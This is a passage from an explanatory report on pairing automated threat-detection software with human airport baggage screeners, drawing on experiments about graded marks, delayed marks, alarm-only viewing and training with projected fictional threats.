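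Scanners that raise fewer false alarms reduce this extra work. In 2020, airports and manufacturers told Huegli and colleagues that CT-based systems could soon have false-alarm rates below 5%. At 5%, with the same hit rate, the extra work would fall to about 30 hours. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) recommends CT for this reason.

All of this evidence is about explosives software. A screener can't tell with much confidence from an image whether an orange block is cheese or explosive, but can often see that a marked "knife" is a pen. On-screen resolution may therefore work better for APIDS, though nobody seems to have compared the two procedures for these systems. CASRA, which began a research project on APIDS in 2021, says it is still unclear how the systems and security officers should work together.

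### If screeners keep judging the marks

Airports that can't open every alarmed bag could tell screeners to inspect the whole image whenever the software raises an alarm. CASRA recommended this after the 2025 experiment in which miscues reduced the detection of knives. The instruction would cost little and directly addresses the problem, but the experiment did not test it. Screeners already know that they should search the whole bag, and a reminder may not change how they search when they have six seconds and passengers are queuing.

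A fixed procedure might work better than a reminder. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) conclude in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* that a step-by-step protocol for resolving alarms could improve screeners' sensitivity with 3D images. Screeners have more time per bag for hold baggage than for cabin baggage. For cabin bags, the protocol could require screeners to search the rest of the image before ruling on the mark. This order is an inference from the eye-tracking studies, in which people who looked at a misplaced mark first had less time for everything else.

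### Showing how confident the software is

A bag that falls just short of the software's threshold looks the same on the screen as one in which it found nothing suspicious at all. A second, fainter mark would separate them. Suppose the software in the opening example keeps its usual mark and adds a weak one for anything that would have triggered an alarm at the lower threshold, where its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate 19%:

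| On the screen | Bags with a bomb | Harmless bags | Share with a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mark | 75 | 693 | 1 in 10 |
| Weak mark | 15 | 1,213 | 1 in 82 |
| No mark | 10 | 7,994 | 1 in 800 |

Silent misses would fall from 25 to ten. A weak mark is hardly evidence of a bomb, since one in 82 weakly marked bags would contain one, close to the one in 100 for bags in general. But the screener has less reason to think the bag is safe than if it were unmarked, and should search it as if there were no software.

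Researchers have compared graded marks with on-or-off marks in three experiments, each with 12 to 15 untrained people. Participants looked for a reddish patch of dots among six patches, while a simulated aid supplied independent evidence about each patch. In the graded version, the colour around or beside a patch became stronger the more likely that patch was to be the target. Participants were modestly more accurate with graded marks. In the experiment that also made targets rare, the advantage was weaker, and people missed more of the rare targets with both kinds of mark.

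The third experiment also tested a version that graded only the patches above the usual threshold. This version still beat on-or-off marks, and it would be easier to use on a bag, because grading every part of the image would require a heat map over the objects the screener is trying to see. But it doesn't reduce silent misses, since anything below the threshold still gets no mark. The researchers measured overall accuracy, so they didn't show whether either kind of grading helps people find targets that the aid rates as unlikely.

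Zhou tested a task closer to baggage screening, with much less encouraging results. The study had 18 students, six at each level of software reliability (70%, 80% and 90%), and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. Each student used both a two-message alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and a four-message alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for uncertain cases. With two messages, students' sensitivity (d′) was about 70%, 41% and 11% higher than the software's at the three levels. With four messages, students' sensitivity peaked at 80% reliability and then fell. At 90% reliability, their d′ with four messages was 1.87, well below the 2.56 they could have had by always following the software's advice.

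That result is odd, because the extra messages should have been especially useful for finding what the 90% software missed. Per 100 images, the software showed "Possible safe" about nine times and "Safe" 57 times. Two of the "Possible safe" images and one of the "Safe" images contained a forbidden item. A student who searched the "Possible safe" images thoroughly therefore had a good chance of finding two of the three missed items. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion when the software was nearly always right.

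Six students are too few to settle this. Each saw about three unmarked threats with each kind of alarm at 90%, or about 18 across the group, and the analysis doesn't separate these from the marked threats. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the software, which could overstate how well people and software perform together.

Weak marks would also add clutter. In the example, they raise the number of marked bags from 768 to nearly 2,000, and each extra frame could draw a screener's eyes away from a threat elsewhere. A message about the whole bag would avoid that, but Zhou's four messages were also about the whole bag. Graded marks are worth testing on screeners, but an airport shouldn't yet rely on them to catch unmarked threats.

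### Showing the marks later

Delayed marks can't draw the eyes until they appear. Delaying them reduced misses in Kunar's mammogram searches, and in the second experiment by Drew, Guthrie and Reback it did no detectable harm to the detection of unmarked targets, but neither study tested screeners.

However, people who know that marks are coming may hurry through the first search. This would do harm almost entirely when the software misses a bomb, because no mark appears and the hurried search is the only one. If the software does mark the bomb, anyone who overlooked it at first has a second chance to find it.

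Screeners could hurry their search before the marks appear somewhat before delayed marks became worse than immediate ones. In Drew and colleagues' search for letters, immediate marks lowered the detection of unmarked targets by about 25 percentage points. If delayed marks restored the unaided rate, hurrying would have to lower detection by the same amount to cancel the benefit. Kunar's volunteers evidently did not hurry that much, since they missed fewer cancers overall. But their experiment was short, and screeners would have months to discover that the software usually catches what they skip.

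The airport could guard against this by making screeners record an answer before the marks appear and scoring that answer when the bag contains a fictional threat. If 768 of 10,000 bags needed a second look of three seconds, this would add only about 38 minutes to nearly 17 hours of viewing.

An eye tracker could also direct the second look, by showing screeners the areas they neglected. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes two experiments of this kind, with 45 people in total. After participants answered, the computer divided the image into 24 parts, showed them only the ten where they had looked least, and let them change their answer. Accuracy improved when 25% of images had a target but not when 50% did. The researchers think the improvement was probably a fluke, because the target was in one of the displayed areas on only about 8% of the relevant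 trials. Most missed targets were evidently in places where people had already looked. This feedback might help more after a miscue, when people often fail to look at the threat, but that is only an inference from gaze studies.

### Deciding who looks at which images

With automated decision, the screener doesn't need to see the marks. The software could send bags that trigger an alarm straight to secondary search, while the screener searches every image without its help. Frames wouldn't distract the screener, and their absence wouldn't be reassuring, because the screener wouldn't know whether the software had raised an alarm.

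*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) gives a rough idea of how this would work, using real decisions. Researchers in Beijing ran detection software on 33,819 images of bags from airport checkpoints. More than 100 inspectors had already judged these bags at work, and an expert reviewed their decisions. The researchers then combined the inspectors' decisions with the software's. The last row is recalculated from their counts, for reasons explained below.

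| Rule for stopping a bag | Bags stopped | Contraband missed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector says stop | 9,011 | 9.7% |
| Software says stop | 13,240 | 3.9% |
| Either says stop | 14,324 | 0% |
| Both say stop | 7,927 | 13.7% |

The 0% is too good to be true. The researchers counted all 19,495 bags that both the inspector and the software had cleared as harmless, so no item could escape both. The other figures allow a rough estimate of how many did. Both found 7,448 items, the inspectors alone found 339, and the software alone found 840. If their errors were unrelated, the number that both missed would be

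$$\frac{339 \times 840}{7{,}448} \approx 38,$$

or about 0.4% of all contraband. The true number is higher if the same bags are hard for people and software alike.

Stopping every bag that either the inspector or the software flags would miss far less contraband than the inspectors did alone, but it would mean opening 59% more bags. Most of the contraband was everyday items such as power banks, liquids and lighters, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how well this would work for bombs.

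The "both say stop" rule corresponds to alarm-only viewing, in which a threat gets through if either the software or the screener misses it. The Beijing team reports a miss rate of 3.9% for this rule, the same as for the software alone. That figure uses the inspectors' original decisions to remove false alarms, but leaves out the 840 items that the software flagged and the inspectors cleared. Including them raises the miss rate to 13.7%, which is higher than the rate without software.

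Inspectors might have caught many of those 840 items if they had seen the software's alarm. Screeners who view only images with alarms also have more time for each one, and a larger share of those images contain threats. In the opening example, they would see 768 images instead of 10,000, and one in ten would contain a bomb instead of one in 100. This should improve their judgement of marked objects, but they would still miss the bombs in images without alarms.

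A better argument for alarm-only viewing is the time it takes to search unmarked images. At six seconds each, the 9,232 unmarked images in the example take over 15 hours to view. If screeners find 60% of the 25 bombs in those images, they find about one an hour. If one bag in every 100,000 held a bomb, finding one would take about 1,000 hours of viewing, and an airport might use those hours better elsewhere.

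The case for hiding images becomes stronger as the software improves, but only for threats it is designed to detect. The software would leave other weapons unmarked, however high its advertised hit rate. The case is therefore weakest for those weapons, where a human search is most useful, and the experiments on screeners provide no reason to abandon that search yet.

Zhou's students also tried this arrangement, in which the software hid every image it judged "Safe" (Zhou calls this "automated decision", but it differs from automatic referral). The 70% group found it unacceptable, since the software would have hidden nine of the 30 forbidden items. The 90% group gave it the highest trust ratings of the three alarm types, although only the difference in perceived reliability was larger than chance could easily explain. Zhou left this condition out of the comparison of sensitivity, so the study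 shows that people may be comfortable with hidden images but doesn't establish whether the arrangement is safe.

### Training and testing on unmarked threats

Airports could use the fictional threats they already project into images to find out how well screeners detect threats without a mark, if they scored those separately. One overall hit rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the software marks 75% of the fictional threats:

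| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked threats found | 95% | 85% |
| Unmarked threats found | 40% | 70% |
| Overall hit rate | 81% | 81% |

Screener B is much more useful at a checkpoint that sends every alarmed bag to secondary search. That procedure catches the marked threats anyway, so only the second row matters.

Separate scores need more data. A screener who finds 60% of unmarked threats in the long run could easily score between 40% and 80% on a sample of 25, so it would be unfair to send somebody for retraining on that basis. The average for a whole airport is much more reliable. With 100 screeners and 25 unmarked threats each, it is accurate to within a few points.

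Airports may be able to study miscues without a specially designed experiment. If the software marks something harmless in 7% of passengers' bags, about 700 of 10,000 fictional knives will appear in bags with a false alarm. An airport that records these cases could compare their hit rate with the rate for the rest, and a loss of 16 percentage points would be easy to detect. The comparison should be between bags of similar clutter, because crowded bags may produce more false alarms and also make knives harder to see.

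Fictional threats have been combined with automatic alarms before, in checked baggage screening. Maguire and Dunn evaluated threat image projection for the US Federal Aviation Administration on the CTX 5000, a scanner that detected explosives automatically. Screeners had to learn to tell harmless bags that triggered an alarm from real threats. Such training improves how people judge marks but gives them no reason to look at unmarked areas.

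Including unmarked threats should give them one, but this is an inference from research on rare targets and decision aids, and there appears to be no published test with screeners. The evidence for training tools that use gaze is not much stronger. American Security Today reports that ScreenADAPT, a US government program, uses eye tracking to show trainee screeners where they need to improve and adjusts the training to each of them, but gives no results.

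If most fictional threats come without a mark, screeners may also start to treat marks as irrelevant and dismiss correct ones. The share of fictional threats with a mark should therefore stay close to the software's real hit rate. Automated decision would limit the damage even if screeners did start to ignore marks.

Which threats are left unmarked matters just as much. If an airport removes the marks from a random quarter of its fictional threats, screeners will practise on many that the software would have found. Running every fictional threat through the software first would identify the ones it misses, which may also be harder for people to find.
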